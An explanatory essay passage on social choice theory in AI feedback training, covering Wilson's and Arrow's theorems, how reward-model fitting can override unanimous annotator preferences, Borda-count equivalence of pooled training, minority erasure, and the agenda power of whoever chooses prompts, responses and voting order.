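Suppose the group prefers *a* to *b* whenever everyone does. By non-imposition, there is some profile of individual rankings for which the group ranks *b* at least as high as *c*. If we keep everyone's ranking of *b* against *c* from that profile and put *a* at the top of every list, the group prefers *a* to *b* and, by independence, still ranks *b* at least as high as *c*, so it prefers *a* to *c*. By independence again, it prefers *a* to *c* whenever everyone does. Similar steps extend the result to every other pair. If the group had instead reversed the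 unanimous preference for *a* over *b*, the same reasoning would show that it reverses every unanimous preference.

The remaining possibility is that unanimous preferences always leave the group indifferent. For any two options, if everyone ranks a third above both, the group is indifferent between the third and each of the two. It must therefore be indifferent between those two as well, however people rank them.

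If the group follows unanimous preferences, Arrow's theorem implies that there is a dictator. If the group reverses them, turning its ranking upside down produces a rule that follows them. Arrow's theorem then implies that the new rule has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator of the original rule. Malawski and Zhou conclude that the unanimity condition in Arrow's theorem is "virtually redundant" and that Wilson's theorem is best seen as a refined version of Arrow's.

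This equivalence depends on which profiles can occur. *On the Arrow and Wilson impossibility theorems* (Campbell and Kelly, 2003) gives examples of restricted sets of profiles where one of the two theorems holds and the other fails. Such restrictions matter for models of feedback training that describe each response by a few numerical features and assume that people value those features linearly. In these models, nobody can rank a response strictly best or strictly worst of three if it lies exactly halfway between the other two.

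Relaxing the other conditions a little doesn't help much. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, strengthens non-imposition so that each option must strictly beat every other option at some profile, and replaces independence with a weaker condition called monotonicity. In its normal form, monotonicity requires that if the group prefers *x* to *y* at one profile, it must also do so at any profile where everyone who preferred *x* or was indifferent now prefers *x*. In its inverse form, if the group prefers *y* to *x* at the first profile, it must still do so when those same people all prefer *x*. The result is still a dictator or an inverse dictator. The Borda count fails even this weaker condition. Cato (2012), in *Social choice without the Pareto principle*, derives impossibility results without unanimity under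 several weaker coherence requirements, including one that only strict preferences be transitive.

A rule that satisfies the conditions only most of the time can still be close to a dictatorship. Mossel and Tamuz report a result for strict rankings and balanced rules, which prefer each option of a pair at exactly half of all profiles. If such a rule always gives a coherent ranking and satisfies independence at a large proportion of profiles, it agrees with a dictatorship at a large proportion of them.

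Giving up non-imposition as well allows other rules. Wilson's second theorem assumes only independence. As Mossel and Tamuz explain, some fixed ranking sorts the options into tiers, and no vote can move an option between tiers. Within a tier of three or more options, either the group is always indifferent or a dictator or inverse dictator determines its ranking. Within a tier of two, any rule is possible, including majority voting.

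### Four rules for a fixed list

Wilson's theorems concern complete rankings, but a chatbot developer may only want a choice from one list. *An oligarchy theorem in fixed agenda without Pareto conditions* (Peris and Sánchez, 1999) appears from its title to address this case. The article's catalogue records don't include the theorem, and the title doesn't show which conditions replace unanimity, so they aren't enough to determine whether the theorem covers a given training method.

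The same two economists keep the unanimity condition in related work. Sánchez and Peris (1999), in *Veto in fixed agenda social choice correspondences*, extend older theorems about vetoes to a fixed agenda and conclude that independence and unanimity together imply that some individuals have veto power. A companion working paper, Peris Ferrando and Sánchez (1998), *Fixed Agenda Social Choice Correspondences*, relates the options a rule chooses to the options each individual likes best.

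Independence alone can't produce an oligarchy. The four rules in the table all satisfy Denicolò's independence, which is the strictest of the fixed-agenda versions and requires every chosen option to block every option left out.

| Rule | Follows unanimous preferences? | Can every option win alone? | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose *a* | No | No | Yes |
| Choose Ana's best option | Yes | Yes | No |
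| Choose Ana's worst option | No | Yes | No |
| Majority vote between *a* and *b* only | No | No | Yes |

The rule with a fixed winner passes because it leaves out the same options at every profile. The rule that chooses Ana's best option, making her a dictator, passes because it leaves out an option only when she prefers the chosen one, and as long as she does, the option left out can't be her best. The reverse reasoning applies to the rule that chooses her worst option, making her an inverse dictator.

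In the shortlist vote, either *a* or *b* wins, or both if they tie. If *a* beats *b*, *b* stays out until someone changes their ranking of that pair. Every other response is excluded whatever the annotators prefer, so the rule passes too. It treats annotators alike, and no small group of them controls it. No group of any size is an oligarchy, because an oligarchy would have to be decisive for *c* over *a*, and *a* can win even when every annotator prefers *c*. The proof that power over one pair spreads to all pairs also fails here, because it needs unanimous preferences to exclude options.

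Whoever wrote the shortlist has the power that the annotators lack. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe all came to like the refusal, *c*, best, they couldn't get it. Someone who looked only at the votes would see a fair majority decision.

Non-imposition excludes both the shortlist vote and the fixed winner. For a fixed agenda, it must require that every option wins alone at some profile. Requiring only that every option is sometimes among those chosen is too weak, because a rule that always returns the whole list meets that requirement. That rule is the fixed-agenda counterpart of constant indifference, and it also satisfies independence because it never leaves anything out.

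With the stronger version, the argument that restored unanimity for rankings also works for a single list. Suppose the rule chooses only *c* in some profile, and *a* is then moved to the top of everyone's ranking with nothing else changed. Everyone still ranks *c* against the remaining options as before, so those options stay unchosen, and the rule must choose *a*, *c* or both. If it chooses *a*, then *a* blocks each remaining option whenever everyone prefers *a* to that option, as unanimity requires. If it chooses only *c*, then *c* blocks *a* whenever everyone prefers *a* to *c*, which is the reverse of unanimity. Repeating the step with other options, and moving options to the bottom as well as the top, shows that the rule must either follow unanimity for every pair or reverse it for every pair. Denicolò's theorem then gives a dictator in the first case and, applied to everyone's reversed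 rankings, an inverse dictator in the second.

The shortlist therefore avoids a dictator only because it has two entries. Suppose the developer approves three responses, each of which would be the only winner under some set of rankings. The argument then applies within the shortlist, so a rule that satisfies Denicolò's independence must again follow or reverse one person's preferences. Majority voting no longer works, because majority preferences among three options can form a cycle.

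A weaker independence condition, P-independence, allows rules that neither follow nor reverse unanimous preferences. The Pareto rule satisfies P-independence, and it still does when applied to Ana's ranking and the reverse of Ben's. If Ana ranks the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and Ben ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, this modified rule chooses *a*. If both rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, it keeps all three, although both like *a* best. Any option can win alone under this rule, but Ana can prevent that by ranking the option below another, and Ben can prevent it by ranking the option above another. Both therefore have a veto even though the rule can override their unanimous preference, but Ben's veto works against options he prefers.

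### How fitting a reward model can override everyone

Ordinary training can override a preference that every annotator shares, even though no developer would adopt an inverse dictator on purpose. One cause is that the reward model has to compute scores from features of the responses, so that it can score responses nobody has judged, and this limits the scores it can give. If it could give each response any score, and every annotator judged every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit would rank responses as the Borda count does, and the Borda count never ranks a response above one that everyone prefers to it.

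Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such model. A fixed list of numbers describes each response, and the model scores the response by a weighted sum of those numbers, using weights learned in training. Each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same numbers. Even so, the trained model can score response A below response B when every annotator prefers A.

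The counterexample uses two features and two groups of annotators who disagree about three responses, *s*, *t* and *u*. The first group ranks responses by the sum of the two features. The second group prefers responses with less of the first feature and ignores the other feature. Each response has a near-copy, and the important one is *u′*, the near-copy of *u*. The table gives illustrative numbers for the case where two thirds of the annotators belong to the first group.

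| Response | Features | Value to first group | Value to second group | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| *t* | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| *u* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *u′* | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | just below 0 |

Everyone prefers *u′* to *u*, yet *u* gets the higher score because of the disputed comparisons. Annotators prefer *s* to *t* and *t* to *u* by the same two-to-one majority, so the best fit makes the score gaps in these two comparisons equal. *s* has one more unit of the first feature than *t* and the same amount of the second, while *t* has one more unit of both than *u*. The gaps can therefore be equal only if the second feature has a weight of zero. The first feature has a positive weight because the majority wants more of it, and *u′* scores lower than *u* because it has slightly less of it. The data includes the unanimous preference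 for *u′*, but correcting the error would worsen the fit on the disputed comparisons more than it would improve the fit on this one.

Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry to methods that minimize any of a broad class of convex penalties, including the common hinge and exponential losses. These methods can also fail to reproduce the majority's ranking, even when the majority preferences are coherent and some set of weights would reproduce them. Every linear rule that uses only the majority verdict on each pair can violate unanimity too. The paper constructs a rule that satisfies both conditions, but that rule enforces unanimity directly instead of minimizing a penalty over comparisons.

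Making a reward model more flexible does not guarantee that it will respect a unanimous preference. This matters because real reward models are large neural networks, which are more flexible than a weighted sum. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) replace the weighted sum with a polynomial of any fixed degree *d* and build a dataset of *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses on which the fitted polynomial still overrides a unanimous preference. That is 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The dataset needs only three annotators, two with identical preferences and a third who disagrees with them on every comparison except one. It has enough responses in the right positions that, in the limiting case, the polynomial must be linear to fit the disputed comparisons, and that linear function ranks the agreed pair the wrong way round. Hollender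 and Kraiczy prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, fixed width and bounded parameters.

These proofs show that bad datasets exist, but not how often a real reward model overrides a consensus. In both constructions, the two responses that the model misranks are nearly identical, so the error in the score is tiny. Hollender and Kraiczy accept that full agreement becomes unlikely with many raters, and they apply their results mainly to training on written principles. There the "voters" are a few criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and a violation, which is easier to imagine and harder to excuse, means that a response that is both less helpful and more harmful gets the higher reward.

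One proposed remedy is to change the data. In an idealized setting where the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and the two responses in each pair are always equally far apart, the linear fit respects unanimity under some further assumptions, but it can still fail to follow a coherent majority ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* instead changes the algorithm and keeps the linear model. On synthetic and real preference data, its method violates unanimity and majority consistency less often than the linear Bradley-Terry fit, but doesn't eliminate the violations.

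### Limits on scores, starting models and company policy

A limit on the size of the weights can override even a single annotator's preference. In an example from Hollender and Kraiczy, one person judges three responses, and the total size of the weights is fixed. Two of the comparisons are between responses that are far apart and differ mainly in one feature, while the third is between two responses that are very close together. The fitted model puts nearly all its weight on the feature that matters for the distant pairs, and ranks the close pair in the opposite order from the annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, and suggest that disagreement implicitly creates a similar one, because large scores are penalized heavily when many annotators dispute them.

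The penalty for moving away from the starting model applies at a later stage. In the idealized solution given earlier, the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), up to a common factor. Suppose every annotator prefers *b* to *a*, and the reward model scores *b* higher by 3, which corresponds to a 95% predicted chance that an annotator chooses *b*. If the starting model produced *a* 50 times as often as *b* and β is 1, the trained model still produces *a* about 2.5 times as often. If β is 2, it produces *b* about 8 times as often as *a*. The unanimous preference is overridden unless β times the score gap exceeds the natural logarithm of the old ratio, which is 3.9 here.

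Strictly, the trained model violates unanimity even then, because it still produces *a* some of the time. A more useful test is whether it produces *b* more often than *a*. The annotators can always make it pass that test with a large enough gap, unless the starting model gives *b* a probability of zero, which no reward can raise. In that case the starting model restricts the outcome in the same way as a shortlist.

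A company's own policies can override annotators more directly. The weights on different reward signals can override a unanimous preference in the same way that they can override a majority. If all the annotators prefer *a* and give it a lead of 3, but their signal has a weight of only 30%, then another signal with a weight of 70% and a lead of 2 for *b* will outweigh them, by 1.4 to 0.9. This can be the right result, such as when the other signal limits flattery.

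With fixed weights, a large enough lead among annotators can still outweigh the policy, but under a flat prohibition no set of labels can bring a forbidden response back. In Wilson's second theorem, this corresponds to putting permitted and forbidden responses in separate tiers. The company controls the boundary between the tiers, but annotators can still disagree about the permitted responses. With three or more permitted responses, a rule that always gives a coherent ranking and satisfies independence must either rank them all equally or let one person's preferences decide, whether followed or reversed.

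## The case that pooled labels give influence by share, not to an oligarchy

The theorems that derive a dictator or an oligarchy assume some form of independence. Pooled training violates even the weakest form, so they give no reason to expect one annotator or a few veto holders to control the trained model. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, also consider Arrow's theorem and related results suggestive but not decisive for feedback training, partly because the model changes as the developer collects data.

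Showing that a theorem doesn't apply doesn't establish who has influence. Under idealized conditions, however, pooled training follows a familiar voting rule, and we can check directly whether that rule allows dictators or vetoes.

### From comparisons to Borda scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the rule is the Borda count. Their result needs these conditions:

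- The developer has unlimited comparisons, and every pair of responses comes up equally often.
- The same mix of annotators judges every pair.
- The reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores of the others.
- The training penalty includes a small extra term that grows with the square of each score. Without it, a response that won every comparison would have no best score, because a higher one would always fit better.

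The proof follows from the conditions for the best fit. Let p(*a*, *b*) be the share of comparisons between *a* and *b* that *a* wins. If the score r_a rises slightly, the average penalty on these comparisons changes in proportion to σ(r_a − r_b) − p(*a*, *b*), which is the predicted share of wins minus the actual share. At the best fit, these differences must cancel out over all of *a*'s rivals. Leaving aside the small extra term, this means that for every response *a*

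Σ p(*a*, *b*) = Σ σ(r_a − r_b)

where both sums run over the rivals *b*. The left side is *a*'s Borda score divided by the number of annotators, if they all judge every pair. The right side is the number of wins that the model predicts. The fit therefore gets each response's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Adding 1/2 to both sides treats each response as if it had also met itself and tied. Since σ(0) is 1/2, the sum on the right then covers every response, including *a*, and is the same increasing function of the score for all responses. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score. The extra term adds a positive multiple of r_a to the right side, which also increases with the score, so the ranking is unchanged.

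*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to direct preference optimization. With this method, the Borda ranking applies to the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before, so the starting model still affects how often each response appears.

Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, so the Borda count only approximates their results. But the counterexample from Ge and colleagues showed that shared parameters add another way for opinions about other responses to affect the ranking of a pair, so they don't restore independence.

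### A third option changes the winner

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red has a Borda score of 7, blue has 6 and green has 2, so red wins. Without green, blue beats red by three votes to two.

The winner can also change while green stays on the list. If the two people who rank red first move green to last place, blue wins with 8 points to red's 7. As in the loan example, this violates even weak independence, so the fixed-agenda oligarchy theorem doesn't apply to the rule.

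Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the original rankings gives scores of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. The model predicts that people will choose red over blue 58% of the time, but 60% of them choose blue. Everyone prefers red to green, while two of the five people prefer green to blue. Since the model has only one score per colour, it can't match all three results, and it scores red above blue because red does better against green.

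Maura-Rivero and colleagues reasonably present this as a fault in standard training, since a majority likes blue best and doesn't get it. But the fault is nearly the reverse of an oligarchy, because all three members of the majority prefer blue to red, and even together they can't stop red from being the sole winner.

### Why the decisive groups don't shrink

The majority's problem gets worse as the list of responses gets longer. Suppose there are *m* responses. A group that makes up a share *s* of the annotators puts *x* first and *y* second, and everyone else puts *y* first and *x* last. Divided by the number of annotators, the Borda scores are

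*x*: *s*(*m* − 1)

*y*: *s*(*m* − 2) + (1 − *s*)(*m* − 1)

The first is larger only if *s* is above (*m* − 1)/*m*. The group needs more than half of the annotators with two responses, more than two thirds with three, more than 90% with ten, and more than 99% with a hundred. With three responses, the 60% who like blue best fall short of the two thirds they need. If there are ten responses and the larger group's second choice is the smaller group's first, a tenth of the annotators can keep the favourite of the other nine tenths from winning alone.

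This is the worst case for the larger group. If its members spread their lower rankings evenly over the other responses, instead of all putting *y* second, a two-thirds share is enough for a list of any length.

The same threshold determines which groups are decisive. If every member of a group prefers *x* to *y*, each of them gives *x* a lead of at least one point, and each outsider can give *y* a lead of at most *m* − 1 points. With five annotators and three responses, any four people are decisive, but no three are. Two different groups of four share only three people, so their overlap isn't decisive. The oligarchy proof used independence to show that the overlap of two decisive groups is always decisive, which let it shrink the groups to a small core. In this example, nobody belongs to all five groups of four, so there is no core.

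Under the Borda count, once there are at least as many responses as annotators, only the whole group is decisive. This differs from an oligarchy of everyone because no annotator has a veto in the theorems' sense, which would work whatever the others prefer. Suppose 99 of 100 annotators rank *x* first, and the last one ranks *y* first and *x* second. Then *x* wins alone, even though the last annotator prefers *y*. With at least 100 responses, that annotator could have blocked *x* by ranking it last, but only if nearly all the others agreed on a second choice and the annotator ranked that response first. A minority's power to block therefore depends on where everyone else ranks the alternatives.

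### Labels count equally, people don't

These thresholds can be stated in terms of people only because everyone has supplied the same number of comparisons. Pooled training counts labels, so if an annotator supplies a fraction λ of the comparisons on every pair, their choices make up a fraction λ of each p(*a*, *b*), and therefore of each Borda score.

In the colour example, suppose each of the three people who like blue best supplies twice as many comparisons as each of the other two. Their joint label share rises from 60% to 75%, which is above two thirds, so blue wins even though nobody's preferences have changed. If they each supplied only a third more comparisons than each of the other two, blue would tie with red.

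Someone who supplies enough of the labels can become a dictator. With three responses, a person who supplies 70% of the comparisons on every pair is decisive alone. Pooled training therefore doesn't rule out a dictator the way equal treatment of people would. The argument for pooling is that nobody can become a dictator without supplying most of the data.

Label share also isn't a perfect measure of influence, because annotators differ in how consistently they choose. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer *a* and pick it 55% of the time, while 40 people strongly prefer *b* and pick it 95% of the time. If everyone supplies the same number of labels, *a* wins only 35% of the comparisons, because the larger group's labels mostly cancel each other out.

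Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive a result about proportional influence without giving every response its own free score. They describe each response by a list of features, and each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features. The trained model repeatedly chooses between two responses, picking each with its Bradley-Terry probability. They measure how much each person gains from these choices compared with a coin flip.

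Pooled training provably gives everyone the same expected gain as a lottery that draws an annotator for each choice and follows that person's label. If annotators never make mistakes and each annotator's share of the labels is the same on every query, the lottery is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which draws one participant by lot and follows that person's preference, with chances weighted by label share. Someone who supplied 5% of the labels therefore counts as if they had a 5% chance of deciding. Despite the name, a random dictatorship has no dictator in Arrow's sense unless one person holds all the weight.

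The proof uses the same kind of first-order condition as the Borda result. The fitted model matches the annotators' choices on average, with each choice weighted by the difference in features between the two responses. Because people value those features linearly, matching the averages also matches what each person gains. But the model doesn't have to match the lottery on any single choice.

For example, suppose responses differ only in how direct they are, and the model faces two equally common choices. One response is more direct than the other by one unit in the first choice and by three units in the second. People who like directness supply 60% of the labels on both choices, and people who dislike it supply the rest. The lottery picks the more direct response 60% of the time in both cases, while the fitted model picks it about 54% of the time in the first and 62% in the second. For someone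 who values each unit of directness at one point, the lottery's total advantage over a coin flip is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 0.4 points. The fitted model's advantage is 0.04 × 1 + 0.12 × 3, which is also 0.4.

The result holds only if training queries have the same distribution as queries in use, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may not know that distribution. If label shares vary between queries, the lottery's weights vary too, so an annotator who supplies most of the labels on medical questions has most of the weight on those questions. When annotators make mistakes, those with stronger preferences gain weight because they choose more consistently, as in the example of the 60 and the 40. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between pooled training and the random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as labels become more reliable.

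### Reproducing a split or maximizing reward

The lottery result applies to a model that chooses between responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities for their scores. Reinforcement learning usually favours the higher-scored response more strongly than this, because it trains the model to raise the reward. Suppose 60% of the labels favour *a* over *b*. The fitted score gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the idealized solution, the odds of *a* over *b* in the trained model are the starting odds multiplied by 1.5^β, where β sets how strongly training favours high scores. The table gives the resulting probability of *a* when the model chooses only between these two responses.

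| β | *a* and *b* equally likely at the start | *b* three times as likely at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 60% | 33% |
| 5 | 88% | 72% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Of these settings, only β = 1 with an even start reproduces the 60/40 split. A model that simply maximizes reward always chooses the answer the 60% prefer. The people who supplied the other 40% of the labels then have no visible effect on this choice, although they did reduce the score gap.

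With more than two responses, the group that gets everything can be a minority. In the colour example, if the starting model gives each colour equal probability, β = 1 produces red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. With β = 10, red appears about 95% of the time, although three of the five people like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that the highest-scoring response gets a probability close to one. They concede that this requires a negligible penalty for moving away from the starting model, but they don't find a larger penalty reassuring, because it produces a compromise between the annotators' preferences and a pretrained model that nobody has aligned.

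The claim that influence follows label share is therefore most accurate for the reward model. The developer's choice of β determines how much of that proportionality remains in the outputs users see. This matters most when the same people are outvoted every time. A maximizing model gives most people something if the 40% on one prompt are in the majority on the next. But if they share a language or a religion and disagree with the others on every prompt that touches on it, they may get nothing they want on any of those prompts.

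### What happens to minorities

An obvious objection is that pooling prevents a small group from ruling but neglects minorities. An and Du expect standard training to cause both "minority erasure" and majority dissatisfaction. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The model learns from their labels to leave it out, so the students who need the grant don't hear about it. If 80% of users lose one point from reading about the grant and 20% gain twenty, mentioning it gains an average of 3.2 points per user, yet the preferred answer omits it in 80% of the labels.

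No small group controls this outcome. Majority voting would give the same result, so the example shows that a numerical minority can lose badly, which is a different fault from oligarchy. That fault is hard to rule out completely. Guaranteeing that no majority could ever override the low-income students would give them a veto, and giving every annotator a veto would bring back the paralysis of an oligarchy of everyone. Weaker protection is possible, but it has to let a majority override the minority in some cases.

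Other ways of combining preferences can leave people worse off too. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from a dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. They then simulated pooled training, a random dictatorship with equal weights, and a model that maximizes total welfare. Under all three, some annotators did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random.

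Pooling can also help a minority. In the colour example, two people out of five get their favourite because the other three rank it second. More generally, the Borda count tends to favour responses that nobody ranks very low. Shirali and colleagues regard this as a drawback and illustrate it with three equally common types of people who judge summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
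| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short and long summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and the medium one only 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda score. With Bradley-Terry annotators, it beats each of the others by just 50.3% to 49.7%, so only a model optimised strongly for reward would clearly favour it. If annotators made no mistakes, it would win each comparison by two to one.

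Shirali and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the second least enthusiastic of the four answers highest, although that answer was only the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The average of the groups' estimated rewards was highest for "not at all likely". This is weak evidence about AI feedback, since the respondents were describing their own plans and didn't need a common answer. Shirali and colleagues also had to infer how strongly each group felt from how often its members gave each answer.

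The objection is strongest when it concerns pooled training's discarding of who gave each label. Suppose a quarter of annotators value *a* four points above *b* and pick it 98% of the time, while the rest value *b* 0.67 points above *a* and pick *a* 34% of the time. Together they split 50/50, but *a* is worth 0.5 points more on average. If everyone's preferences were reversed, the labels would still split 50/50, but *b* would be worth more. A developer who sees only anonymous labels can't tell these two populations apart, even with more data or a better fitting method. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that anonymous comparisons can't always identify the ranking by average value when annotators make no mistakes. Shirali and colleagues extended this to noisy annotators under any continuous model of choice.

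Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled training ranks responses by average value if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. The Pell Grant example breaks the first condition, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content.

Recording a little more about annotators helps developers account for differences in their preferences. If a developer knows which pairs of labels came from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people's preferences vary and partly correct direct preference optimization. If every type of person judges every pair, a different method uses only the pairs on which all types agreed and, given enough data, recovers the ranking by average value. When the types choose independently, the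 odds that all of them pick *a* rather than *b* are the product of their separate odds, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their value gaps. This method discards the disagreements, but with more than three types, no method that trains the language model directly can use them and still guarantee the right ranking.

Shirali and colleagues tested the second method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on public chatbot conversations that they had relabelled to simulate three types of people, who preferred short, medium or long texts. A reward model trained on pooled labels agreed with the average preference on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For direct preference optimization, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Pooling lowered agreement by about four percentage points in this test, but real disagreements are rarely as simple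 as a preference for length.

Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment on real labels based on conflicting criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, half the comparisons record which response was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both together, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 3.7%, and the pooled one for 25.1%. The pooled result is close to the midpoint, as one might expect from equal label shares. But the two halves didn't have equal influence on ordinary requests, where the pooled model identified the more helpful response 68.2% of the time, much closer to the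 helpfulness model's 72.6% than to the harmlessness model's 49.5%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that estimate a range of values for each response, without labels showing which half of the data each comparison came from. When they scored each response by the bottom of its range, one version chose the harmful response for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks and had 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. Under this scoring, strong disapproval on one standard can outweigh approval on the other, which gives a minority's strongest objections something close to a veto. However, An and Du still list minority protection as an open problem, because models tailored to subgroups can become unstable or easy to manipulate.

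## The case that power lies with whoever chooses the options

A label share measures a share of the comparisons that annotators label, but someone else arranges those comparisons. The Borda result assumes that every pair of responses comes up equally often, which doesn't happen by itself. Someone collects the prompts, a model writes the responses, and some procedure determines which two an annotator sees. On the third view, most of the power lies in these choices. The fixed-agenda theorems assume a fixed list of options, but a developer can change the list at any time.

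### Prompts, responses, pairs, guidelines and rounds

Suppose 70% of annotators want a direct answer to a coding question, but only 30% want one when the question is about their family. If the reward model learns a single preference about directness from both kinds of question, direct answers get 62% of the labels when 80% of the questions are about coding, and 38% when 20% are. The choice of prompts reverses the result without changing or excluding anyone's opinion. A flexible reward model could learn a separate preference for each kind of question, but only if the dataset has enough of both.

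The developer doesn't always pick the prompts. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) cites a 2022 Anthropic paper on training in which crowd workers could talk to a model about any topic they liked, so the workers helped decide which topics the training covered.

They had less say over the responses, which usually come from a language model. Suppose the current model recommends the loan in 90% of its responses and stays neutral in the rest. Two random responses will differ on whether to recommend the loan only 18% of the time. In 81% of pairs, both recommend it, so annotators can only say which recommendation they prefer. If the model never refuses, nobody can vote for a refusal, just as nobody could get a response missing from the two-option shortlist.

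The developer also decides which responses to pair and how often to show each pair, which matters more than it might seem.

Labeling guidelines affect the votes rather than the options. In the loan example, two of the three annotators prefer *a*, the recommendation, to *b*, the neutral answer. If the guidelines require them to mark down one-sided advice, all three may pick *b*, and the dataset will record a unanimous preference for *b*. Any aggregation rule, however fair, would then combine rankings that partly reflect the developer's preferences.

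Finally, the developer decides which responses enter the next round of training. In the earlier example of a two-thirds majority for *a*, training with β = 5 reduced *b* to about 3% of the model's responses. When the developer samples new pairs from this model, about 6% of them include *b*. A response that loses one round of voting may therefore rarely appear in the next, unless the developer adds it back.

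### The order of votes in a cycle

The classic demonstration of agenda power uses a majority cycle like the earlier one. Now one third of the annotators rank the loan responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the last third rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Again *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, and *c* beats *a*. The group votes on one pair, and the winner then faces the remaining response.

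| First vote | Then the winner faces | Winner if people vote sincerely | Winner if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | *c* | *c* | *b* |
| *b* against *c* | *a* | *a* | *c* |
| *c* against *a* | *b* | *b* | *a* |

If people vote sincerely, the response that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the winner, even though every vote is a fair majority decision.

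If voters look ahead, the winner in each row changes, but the setter can still get any result by choosing the right row. In the top row, voters can work out that *a* would lose to *c* in the second vote and that *b* would beat *c*. The opening vote is then in effect a choice between *c* and *b*, which *b* wins.

The setter can pick the winner by choosing the order of votes only when majority preferences form a cycle. If one response would beat each of the others in a majority vote, it wins in every order, and the setter can stop it only by leaving it off the list.

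### A setter who reacts to each vote

With longer lists, voters who look ahead can constrain the setter, but only if the setter must announce the order in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a legislature that starts with a default policy. In each of a limited number of rounds, the setter proposes an alternative, and a majority vote decides whether it becomes the new default. The default after the last round takes effect. The voters foresee what will follow from each vote, and the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals.

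The paper's central condition is manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Ali and colleagues prove that when the list is finite, nobody is indifferent between options, and there are enough rounds, the setter is certain to get their favourite from any starting point if and only if the problem is manipulable. One round fewer than the number of options is enough.

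Their example has four options. The setter ranks them *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the default is *z*, which the setter likes least. The voters' rankings, with the familiar names added, are as follows.

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Ben | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Chloe | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

In the last round, the setter proposes their favourite among the options that would beat the current default. They propose *y* if the default is *z*, *x* if the default is *y*, and *w* if the default is *x*. Working backwards from these choices gives the final result for every default and number of rounds left.

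| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| *y* | *x* | *w* | *w* |
| *x* | *w* | *w* | *w* |
| *w* | *w* | *w* | *w* |

With three rounds left, the setter proposes *y*. If it passes, *y* becomes the default for the last two rounds, and the result will be *w*. If it fails, *z* stays the default, and the result will be *x*. Ana and Chloe both prefer *w* to *x*, so they vote for *y*, even though Ana likes *y* least of all. They then vote for *x* and for *w*. The group ends up with *w*, although all three voters prefer *z*, the option they started with. Voting no wouldn't have kept *z*, because the setter would have made another proposal that beat it.

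If the setter had to announce the same three proposals in advance, the result would be *y*. Once *y* is the default, Ben and Chloe can safely reject *x* because they know the last proposal will be *w*, which loses to *y*. A setter who could react to that rejection would propose *x* again, and it would pass. Rejecting *x* the first time would then lead to *x*, while accepting it would lead to *w*. Ben would still vote no, but Chloe prefers *w* to *x*, so she would join Ana in accepting.

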